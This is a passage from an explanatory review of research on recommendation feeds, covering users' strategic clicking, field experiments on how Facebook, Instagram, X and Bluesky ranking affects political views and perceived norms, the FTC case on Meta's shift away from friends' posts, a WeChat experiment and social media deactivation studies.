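Viewers also choose what to watch based on how they expect the app to respond. Imagine that someone enjoys cat videos but does not want a feed full of them. The next one would give them 3 units of enjoyment. They expect the ten items after it to be worth 20 units if they skip it, but only 15 if they watch it and the app shows them more cats. Watching would total 18 units and skipping 20, so they skip a video they would have enjoyed. If they believed that the app used only likes to choose later items, they would watch the video without liking it, for a total of 23, even though their taste for cats was the same.

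Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, used a music player they had built to test whether people behave differently when they think their behaviour will shape their recommendations. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the rest that the study was about the public's taste in music. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third group neither. The player chose every song at random, so any differences between the groups had to come from what participants believed.

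Among the 657 people in the final sample, those who had heard about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. People expecting personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to train the algorithm faster. Participants over 35 adapted as well as younger ones.

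People might have pressed the buttons more because the researchers had mentioned them. Cen and colleagues reply that participants who were told only about listening time gave fewer likes than the group with no information, even though nobody had told them to. Those expecting recommendations also used controls that the instructions never mentioned, such as pause and rewind, more often. These are good answers, but if people were planning ahead, information about the algorithm should have affected those who expected recommendations from it more than the others, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. Some participants may have been following a hint or acting out of habit.

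In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they definitely tried to influence the algorithms they used in daily life. Some browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods, and others ignored things they liked so that an app would not "pigeonhole" them.

Such behaviour complicates the idea of revealed preference. In the model of the user with an impulsive side, clicks mislead because the person's impulses conflict with what they want on reflection. Here the person may know exactly what they want, but they also click to influence what the system shows them, so the meaning of a click depends on how they think the system works. If a platform trains a model on data from one ranking system and then announces a new one, people may click differently, making the old data a poor guide to their behaviour.

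Steering can also make clicks more informative. Someone who skips a song they secretly love because they want to discover new music is showing what they want to hear in future, which may matter more to them than enjoying that one song. But this works only if users understand the system. Someone who replies to an infuriating post on X to tell its author off may end up seeing more posts like it.

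## Do engagement-ranked feeds change political views and how opponents see each other?

Milli and colleagues found that engagement-based ranking showed Twitter users more anger and partisan hostility than a chronological feed would have. But people can read an angry post without changing their views, so studies of what feeds contain cannot settle whether feeds change people's politics. Four research groups have tested this with field experiments, and their results seem to conflict. Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram made no measurable difference to political attitudes, while switching on X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right. Another experiment on X made people feel slightly warmer or colder towards the other party within days, and one on Bluesky changed what people believed about each other but not what they posted.

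People's opinions on policy, their feelings about opponents and their beliefs about what others think can each change separately. Part of the conflict comes from treating them as one outcome.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta let outside academics design experiments on its platforms around the 2020 American presidential election. The best known, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave some volunteers a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left others with the usual one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

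The volunteers, who were unusually heavy users, spent about a fifth less time on the platforms with the chronological feed than with the algorithmic one. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that those with the algorithmic feed spent 73 per cent more time per day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that some of the time no longer spent on the platforms went to TikTok and YouTube.

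The chronological feed also changed what people saw, in ways that a critic of algorithms might not expect:

| Content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

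After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or whether people said they had voted.

One possible reason is that the changes in content cancelled out, since people saw fewer uncivil posts but more politics and more untrustworthy sources. According to Iyer, the researchers suggested, among other things, that three months may be too short and that the volunteers still read posts from friends whose feeds used the algorithm. Those friends could still pass on outrageous stories that the ranking had shown them.

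Other experiments in the project made more targeted changes to the feed, also without measurable effects on polarisation. One cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Another removed reshared posts, which more than halved the political news people saw and left them knowing less about the news. A third experiment, reported in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), cut posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent. But all took place during the same bitter campaign, when persuading anyone may have been unusually hard. They are weaker evidence about calmer times or other countries.

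### Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate Meta dataset to follow views of more than a thousand news sources. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent during the period from election day, 3 November, to the following March. The volunteers assigned the usual feed therefore probably had an altered one for 50 of the experiment's 90 days.

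Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Some readers took this as evidence that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation, but Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of the gap may come from the temporary measures.

A rough calculation suggests that the measures explain only part of the gap. If they cut the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent for 50 of the 90 days, they lowered its average over the experiment by about 13 per cent. Without them, the chronological feed would have contained about 46 per cent more untrustworthy content than the algorithmic one, instead of 69 per cent more. But the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the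 measures' effect.

*Science*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism with an editorial. The editorial said the measures may have influenced the study's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta replied that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much, Courthouse News reports in *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Guess and colleagues agreed that their results apply only to the algorithm in use at the time, but stood by their conclusions.

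The criticism weakens the findings about exposure more than those about attitudes. Cutting untrustworthy content by 70 per cent had no measurable effect on attitudes, so a 24 per cent cut in the comparison group is unlikely to have hidden such an effect. But the public does not know what most of the 63 changes did. If they also made the feed less inflammatory, the study compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild algorithm and could have missed harm caused by the normal ranking.

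### Switching X's algorithm on and off

By 2020 most Facebook users had spent years with a ranked feed. If it had already made lasting changes to their politics, three months without it might not reverse them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested switching in both directions between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. They worked without the company's help, since X let users choose either feed.

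In the summer of 2023, researchers paid 4,965 active American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 3,759 of them had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 1,206 the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch feeds, and the rest stayed on the one they had. About 85 per cent said they kept to their assigned feed all or most of the time.

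Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved several opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. The share without a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 40.9 per cent among those who switched and 33.4 per cent among those who stayed. People who switched also gave more priority to issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

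The researchers combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. The algorithm moved this index 0.12 standard deviations (SD) to the right, enough to take a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large.

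Switching the algorithm off did not move people back. The estimated shift was 0.02 SD, also to the right, with a margin of error of about 0.04 SD either way. If switching it off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have moved 0.12 SD to the left, which is well outside that range. The difference between the effects of switching it on and off is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling error.

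Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation, and the estimates were almost exactly zero. This is compatible with the shift in opinions, because an independent can become more worried about immigration without liking Democrats any less. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

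Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each feed:

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

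The largest change was that posts from news organisations fell by more than half. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, though liberal posts remained about twice as common in both feeds.

Engagement could explain why conservative posts gained. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted the most engaging political content, which happened to be conservative. Elon Musk's preferences could also have influenced the ranking. He had bought the company more than six months earlier, though he did not endorse Trump until the following year. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier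 research which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Musk owned the company. That makes his influence a less likely explanation, but an experiment that switches the whole algorithm on or off cannot rule it out.

### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Suppose it shows someone a post by a conservative activist, and they follow the activist. If they switch back to the chronological feed, they will still see the activist's posts.

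Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not switch. The researchers then compared the chronological feeds the two groups would have seen after the experiment. Posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, a difference that had not existed at the start. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the accounts they followed.

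This mechanism would also explain why quitting a platform can have political effects even though switching off its algorithm does not. Someone who deactivates an account stops seeing posts from everyone they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. In a similar experiment in 2020, leaving Facebook reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers set in advance.

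However, no participant on X switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers inferred that the effect persists by comparing people new to the algorithm with people who had long used it, and the two groups may differ. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

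The new follows also look too rare to explain the whole shift. Fewer than 4 in 100 people followed a conservative account when they otherwise would not have, while between 5 and 8 in 100 gave different answers about Trump or Zelensky. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more. Others may have been persuaded by what they read and not needed to see more of it to keep their new opinion.

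### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching between two feeds changes the amount of news, entertainment, politics and abuse all at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted only political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or disregard for democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to any cooperation between the parties. An AI model checked each political post for eight such attitudes, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

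In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could re-rank their feeds as they loaded. The experiment lasted ten days, but the extension changed nothing for the first three so that the researchers could record normal behaviour. In one part of the study, with 727 people, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics to the treatment group's feeds. Each part had a control group with an unchanged feed.

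After a week of re-ranking, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the 100-degree thermometer than their control group did. Those who had seen more hostile posts rated them 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group did. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals running from less than 0.2 degrees to more than 4. If the ratings have an SD of about 30 degrees, these effects are roughly 0.07 and 0.08 SD. Piccardi and colleagues compare them with three or more years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The comparison makes a small effect easier to picture, but a change measured the day after a one-week experiment may fade, whereas the decades-long trend has persisted.

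The changes in mood were even briefer. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

The two treatments had surprisingly similar effects on warmth, given how differently they changed the feed. Hostile posts normally made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw. One treatment removed 91 per cent of them, or nearly a tenth of the feed. The other increased them by 23 per cent, which added posts equal to only about 2.4 per cent of the feed. Perhaps hostile posts have more influence when they come from the reader's own side, as all the added ones did. The estimates are also so uncertain that the similarity could be a coincidence.

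The size of the change to the feed also helps to explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect when Guess and colleagues did not. Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43 per cent, but these made up only 3.2 per cent of posts to begin with, so it removed about 1.4 per cent of the feed. The experiment on X removed about seven times as much. If feelings changed in proportion, people on Facebook would have become about 0.3 degrees warmer. With a standard deviation of 30 degrees and 23,000 people split evenly, a simple comparison would need a difference of about 0.8 degrees to be statistically significant. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would lower that threshold, but an effect of 0.3 degrees would still be hard to detect. The comparison between the studies is rough because they counted different posts. For example, a swear word can make a post uncivil, but a polite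 call to cancel an election might count only as hostile.

Piccardi and colleagues did not test engagement-based ranking. They found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This suggests that engagement-based ranking would promote political posts in general, including hostile ones. Milli and colleagues' audit suggests a stronger effect on Twitter, where the algorithm increased the share of political tweets that were hostile.

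The researchers detected no significant change in visits, time spent or reposting, and they suggest that a platform could demote hostile posts at little commercial cost, but the study was too small to establish this. The repost rate was 0.46 per cent among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74 per cent in the control group. That difference could be chance, but it would matter to a platform if it were real. The participants also already had a fair amount of politics in their feeds.

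### What Bluesky users believed about each other

People also use feeds to judge what others are like. If 5 per cent of a person's neighbours post furiously about politics but write half of the posts at the top of the feed, that person may conclude that half the neighbourhood is furious. Psychologists use the term "perceived norms" for beliefs about what a group does or approves of.

William Brady, who led the 2021 study of outrage on Twitter, and his colleagues tested this on Bluesky, where outsiders can supply feeds. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, which they called "diversified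 extremity", reduced the reach of very prolific posters and favoured constructive posts over toxic ones.

The engagement-based feed contained more political posts and more moral outrage than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that both were about 37 per cent higher before the election and nearly 80 per cent higher after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a post-election increase of 57.3 per cent for political posts, so the figure of nearly 80 per cent may apply only to outrage. By either figure, the same kind of ranking had a larger effect after the election, so a single measurement of amplification may not hold a month later.

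Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political. If the chronological feed had the same share, a 57.3 per cent increase over it would make about 38 per cent of the engagement-based feed political. Someone who assumed the engagement-based feed was a fair sample would overestimate how much Bluesky users talk about politics.

Participants with the engagement-based feed overestimated partisan animosity, meaning that they thought people in their network disliked the other party more than they really did. They were also worse at judging what their network thought of toxic language, though not in the way the researchers expected. Seeing more toxic posts might be expected to make people think that others approve of them. Instead, these participants thought that their network was less tolerant of toxic language than it actually was. (One of Brady's quotations in the university's press release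 describes the opposite error, but his explanation of the result fits only this version.)

Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often attract angry replies. A reader who sees angry replies to an insult may conclude that everybody disapproves of insults. This is plausible, but Brady proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs its own test. Researchers could show people the same toxic posts with and without the replies, then ask how acceptable they think others would find the posts.

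*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four earlier experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement-based ranking led participants to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content that favoured their own side, and this overestimate predicted stronger intentions to post it. The two findings are compatible, because people can overestimate how common a behaviour is and also underestimate how many others accept it.

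On Bluesky itself, the engagement-based feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or highly emotional content, whichever feed they used. Participants in the simulation reported what they would do, which is easier than doing it. Eight weeks may also be too short for new beliefs about others to affect behaviour.

People with the alternative feed saw less toxic content and outrage than those with the engagement-based feed and judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts. After the election, they also said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Some of the fall in toxic posts was by design, because the university's description and the study's supplementary material both show that the formula took toxicity into account. Kellogg Insight instead presents the fall as a by-product of limiting extreme users and says that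 the feed was not programmed to moderate content. The experiment cannot show how much of the fall came from limiting the most prolific users, or which part of the formula people enjoyed.

Results from the simulated platform give a reason for caution about such redesigns. The researchers also used it to test bridging, which favours content valued by people on opposing sides. Bridging reduced moral and emotional posts but led participants to underestimate how common some of them were. People who use a calmer feed may therefore be surprised by how angry their neighbours are.

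### The evidence against strong filter bubbles

In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalised services would surround people with information they already agreed with. If that were the main problem with engagement-based ranking, switching to a chronological feed should show people more opposing views.

Facebook's algorithmic feed showed people more posts from sources on the other political side than its chronological feed did (20.7 per cent of what they saw, against 18.7 per cent), according to Iyer. It also showed more from like-minded sources (53.7 per cent, against 48.1 per cent), and so less from the middle. On X, the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. For Republicans and independents, that share rose slightly, from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. Gauthier and colleagues also cite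 several studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles.

Most people's feeds favour like-minded sources but also include others. The median American Facebook user in 2020 got 50.4 per cent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from the other side, with the rest coming from sources that leaned neither way. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Much of what like-minded sources posted had nothing to do with politics, such as news of a cousin's new kitchen.

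Political news was much more divided. Iyer describes a study of links seen by 208 million American Facebook users, which found that the audience for a typical conservative's news sources was about 35 percentage points more conservative than the audience for a typical liberal's. The division was wider among links people saw than among those they could have seen, and wider still among those they clicked or shared. Ranking probably contributed to this, but so did people's own choices. Links from pages and groups, which people join by interest, had more divided audiences than links from friends. Political news links made up only 3.9 per cent of what people saw, so their audiences could be sharply divided while the feed as a whole was fairly mixed.

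In their review *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that people's average exposure to problematic content is low, that algorithms are not largely responsible for it, and that public debate exaggerates social media's role in polarisation. The Facebook data support the claim about averages, but *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* found that exposure to sources of misinformation was highly concentrated, so a low average can hide a small group with very high exposure. The evidence that algorithms matter little relies partly on the disputed comparison from 2020.

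*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which ranking that both rewarded engagement and personalised results led people towards more extreme content and made audiences more divided. This is evidence about what people read, but it doesn't show whether they changed their minds.

Even without a strong filter bubble, people can encounter the other side every day and see mostly its insults, or its worst remarks as quoted by their own side. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Quattrociocchi observes that experiments which adjust the mix of left and right content often have little effect, while reducing animosity has a measurable one. The results from Facebook and X fit that pattern.

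### Why the experiments seem to disagree

| Study | Platform and participants | Change tested | Length | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook (about 23,000) and Instagram (about 21,000), 2020 | Algorithmic to chronological feed | 3 months | Affective and issue polarisation | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X (1,206), 2023 | Chronological to algorithmic feed | 7 weeks | Policy and news attitudes | 0.12 SD to the right |
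| | | | | Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X (3,759), 2023 | Algorithmic to chronological feed | 7 weeks | All of the above | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X (727), 2024 | Hostile political posts moved down | 7 days, after 3 days of baseline | Warmth towards the other party | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X (529), 2024 | Hostile political posts added | 7 days, after 3 days of baseline | Warmth towards the other party | 2.5 degrees colder |
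| Brady and colleagues | Bluesky (2,000 across three feeds), 2024 | Engagement-based instead of chronological feed | 8 weeks | Beliefs about other users | Less accurate; animosity overestimated |

Studies that tested the same thing agree. Switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X, and switching between the standard feeds in either direction did not change affective polarisation. The rightward shift on X appeared only when people switched the algorithm on, which nobody tested on Meta's platforms. The change in warmth towards opponents appeared only when researchers singled out hostile posts and moved many of them.

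The direction of the switch may therefore well explain why Gauthier and colleagues found an effect and Guess and colleagues did not. But the platform, the year and the outcome also differed. X had more politics in its feeds than Facebook, and it had a new owner. Gauthier and colleagues asked about current events, such as the investigations into Trump, and people's views on these may be easier to change than their party loyalties. They also measured which way opinions moved, whereas polarisation is how far apart people are. If everyone on Facebook had shifted to the right by the same small amount, the distance between the parties' supporters would have stayed the same.

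Comparing the two halves of the X experiment avoids differences in platform, year and outcome, since all participants answered the same questions about the same service in the same summer. The halves still differ in the direction of the switch and in the kind of person who had chosen each feed. A better test would assign new users to one feed or the other when they open an account, then switch a random half of each group several months later. Because nobody would have chosen their first feed, the researchers could see whether the algorithm's effect persists after users are switched off it.

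These experiments also give limited evidence about the engagement weights, because switching on X's algorithm changes other things too. Brady and colleagues came closest to isolating ranking by engagement, because they built the feeds themselves, but their main results concern what people believe about others on a small, left-leaning network. To isolate the weights on X, a researcher would need to keep the candidate posts and personalisation the same and change only the ranking formula.

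These studies all changed the feeds of only a small fraction of a platform's users, so they would miss most system-wide effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit individual outcomes but work badly for society-wide ones such as polarisation, where people constantly influence each other. A modelling study, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), estimates what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. In the model, the debate became consistently less segregated, and users retweeted less on average, although they retweeted more in about a third of the months. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation when individuals switched to a chronological feed. These results are compatible, because the structure of a debate can change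 while people's feelings about their opponents stay the same.

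## What happens to friendship and everyday contact?

Friends' posts once filled most of the feed on Facebook and Instagram. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The court was ruling on a claim by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Meta had monopolised apps for keeping up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, partly because its apps had come to compete with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has asked an appeal court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

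In the two years to January 2025, the share of time people spent on friends' posts fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Most of the lost share went to Reels, where an algorithm picks short videos by strangers for each viewer. The share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram over the same period.

The share of time people spend on friends' posts can fall without the number of minutes falling. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes a day on Instagram, 6 of them on friends' posts, and then starts watching Reels for another 14 minutes. Friends' share drops from 20 to about 14 per cent, but the person still spends 6 minutes on their posts. *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025) argues that Reels mostly added time in this way. But friends' original posts now make up fewer than 15 per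 cent of items in Facebook's main feed and 5 per cent in Instagram's, so the older parts of the apps have changed too.

### Why friends' posts declined

The court traced the change to several causes, some of which had nothing to do with ranking. The share of Americans who owned a smartphone rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to 91 per cent by 2024. Many found they would rather text a group of close friends than broadcast to a thousand acquaintances. Posting in public also went out of fashion. Faster and cheaper mobile data made it practical to watch video anywhere. Friend lists aged, so someone who joined Facebook at university might still get updates from a person they met at a party fifteen years ago. Recommendation algorithms also improved, and TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed built around them, which Meta copied.

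Meta attributed most of the decline in friends' posts in its feeds to people posting less. According to an internal Instagram presentation, ranking was unlikely to be the cause, and the app was running out of friends' posts to show. Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, also testified that people were posting less, as reported in *FTC v. Meta*, The Verge's coverage of the trial.

The FTC argued that Meta had neglected friends' posts. In a 2021 review, the company listed problems with these posts among users' main complaints about the feed, and users wanted to see more posts from friends. The agency also disputed how much TikTok had contributed to Meta's shift towards strangers' posts. Time per user on the older parts of the apps had levelled off by 2017 on Facebook and early 2018 on Instagram, before TikTok was a serious rival. In the FTC's account, Meta made the shift because friends post a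 limited amount and it needed a new way to increase time spent.

Both explanations could be right, because each change can reinforce the other. If strangers' videos push a holiday photograph down the feed, fewer friends see it and respond, and the person who posted it has less reason to post another. Twitter's experiment with extra attention suggests that this effect is small for most people. But the experiment lasted only two weeks, while Facebook users have had years to notice that they get fewer responses. Meta's evidence that people post less therefore doesn't rule out ranking as one of the reasons.

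### Meta's experiments with friends' posts

Facebook once showed some users 20 per cent more content from friends and others 20 per cent less. The court reports that time on the app hardly changed in either group. When Instagram introduced Reels, it withheld them from one group of users. People with Reels, by contrast, spent 48 per cent more time on Instagram than those without, opened it over 10 per cent more often and were about 5 per cent less likely to stop using it. Boasberg acknowledged that users in surveys asked for more posts from friends, but concluded from their behaviour that they preferred the videos.

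The first experiment made only a small change. If 15 of every 100 posts come from friends, a 20 per cent increase raises that to 18, which a user might not notice. The result also shows that Facebook could have given people somewhat more of what they asked for with almost no reduction in the time they spent. A team judged on time spent would have no reason to do so, because the change would not increase that time. As the court describes them, neither experiment measured whether people knew more about their friends' lives or felt closer to them.

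Another experiment, described in a 2021 presentation, encouraged people to share more original posts. They did, but they also spent less time on Facebook and opened it less often, according to *Getting people to share more with their friends isn't always worthwhile*, another of The Verge's trial reports. Their score for "meaningful social interaction", a metric Facebook introduced in 2018 to bring friends and families closer, also fell. The public account does not explain how the experiment worked, so people may have spent less time on Facebook because a prompt irritated them, not because of the posts themselves.

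Facebook has since added a separate tab for friends' posts. Boasberg remarked during the trial that this might let the company show even fewer friends' posts in the main feed, since anyone who complained could go to the tab.

Much of the sharing between friends has moved to private messages. The court found that people are now more likely to scroll through recommended videos and send one to a friend than to post about themselves. A woman who sends her cousin a funny video has been in touch, even if she shares no news about herself. Figures on time spent viewing friends' posts exclude these messages and conversations in separate apps such as WhatsApp, so they overstate the decline in contact between friends. The court had no evidence on whether the messages are as good for a friendship as the posts they replaced.

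### Articles from friends and from an algorithm

Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, compared recommendations from friends with those from an algorithm on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Their experiment ran for two weeks in January 2022 and randomly assigned 2,141,267 users of the app's "Top Stories" channel to three groups of about 714,000. One group saw articles chosen by an algorithm trained to raise clicks, likes and return visits. The second saw articles their contacts had endorsed, newest first, with the contacts' names. The third also saw articles their contacts had endorsed, but without the names, so comparing it with the second group isolates the effect of knowing which friend had recommended an article.

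The researchers sorted articles into 60 topics and counted a topic as new to a reader if the reader had not clicked on an article about it in the previous month. Friends' recommendations showed people about 1.3 per cent more new topics than the algorithm's did. But the articles people clicked were 2.8 per cent more likely to be on a new topic if the algorithm had chosen them than if they came from unnamed friends. Naming the friends raised that likelihood by 0.7 per cent. People in all three groups preferred familiar topics, but the algorithm was better than friends at finding unfamiliar ones they would open.

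Huang and colleagues take this as evidence against filter bubbles. The effects are small, though the true gap between friends' articles and the algorithm's choices is probably larger, because WeChat filled the feed with the algorithm's choices whenever friends' articles ran out. The topics were also broad, such as "education" or "religion", so a reader could explore several without seeing an opposing view.

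*AI versus Friends in Recommending Online Content* (2023), a seminar abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the algorithm's recommendations led to more clicks and reading time, while friends' recommendations led people to share more and to keep coming back. The friends' names contributed to the higher retention. A team that judged the channel by clicks would therefore replace friends with the algorithm, but might keep them if it judged by retention. On Instagram, strangers' videos improved both time and retention, so the WeChat result may not extend to video or to apps that people use less for messaging. The experiment recorded what people did with articles, so it doesn't show whether they saw their friends any less.

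### Leaving for a few weeks

Researchers have more direct evidence on friendship and mood from experiments in which they paid people to deactivate their accounts. These experiments measure the effect of leaving a whole platform, so they can't isolate the effect of engagement-based ranking.

The best-known study is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The researchers compared 580 people assigned to deactivate with 1,081 who stayed. Leaving freed about an hour a day. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) reports that those who left spent more time offline, including with family and friends and in front of the television, and less time on other social media. Their well-being improved slightly, and the gains were clearer for happiness, life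 satisfaction, depression and anxiety than for loneliness. Many continued to use Facebook less after the experiment.

Allcott and a larger team, working with Meta, ran a much bigger version before the 2020 election. They paid some Facebook or Instagram users to stay off the platform for six weeks and compared them with others who stayed off for only the first week.

| Platform and year | People | Time away | Improvement in mood or well-being | Where it would move a person from the middle |
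|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,661 | 4 weeks | 0.09 SD | 54th percentile |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks, against 1 | 0.06 SD | 52nd percentile |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks, against 1 | 0.04 SD | 52nd percentile |

All three effects are very small, but they are averages, so some people may have gained much more and others may have missed their friends. The timing may also matter, since staying off Facebook could be more of a relief during a bitter campaign than at other times.

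Whether people spend the time they save with friends depends on what else is on their phones. For the FTC case, the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those paid cut their use by about two thirds. The court reports that, among other apps, those who cut back on Facebook added the most time on YouTube, followed by Instagram and TikTok. This seems to conflict with the 2018 finding that people used other social media less, but List's participants could keep their accounts, and short videos were widespread by then. His software recorded only phone use, so it could not detect extra time with friends.

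Some smaller trials have found larger social benefits. In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked some of 143 American students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes a day each. After three weeks these students reported less loneliness and depression than the control group. In a 2025 trial with 467 people, Noah Castelo and colleagues blocked mobile internet for two weeks, which removed far more than social media, and participants spent more time socialising in person. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), with 625 recruits, applies the same method to AI use.

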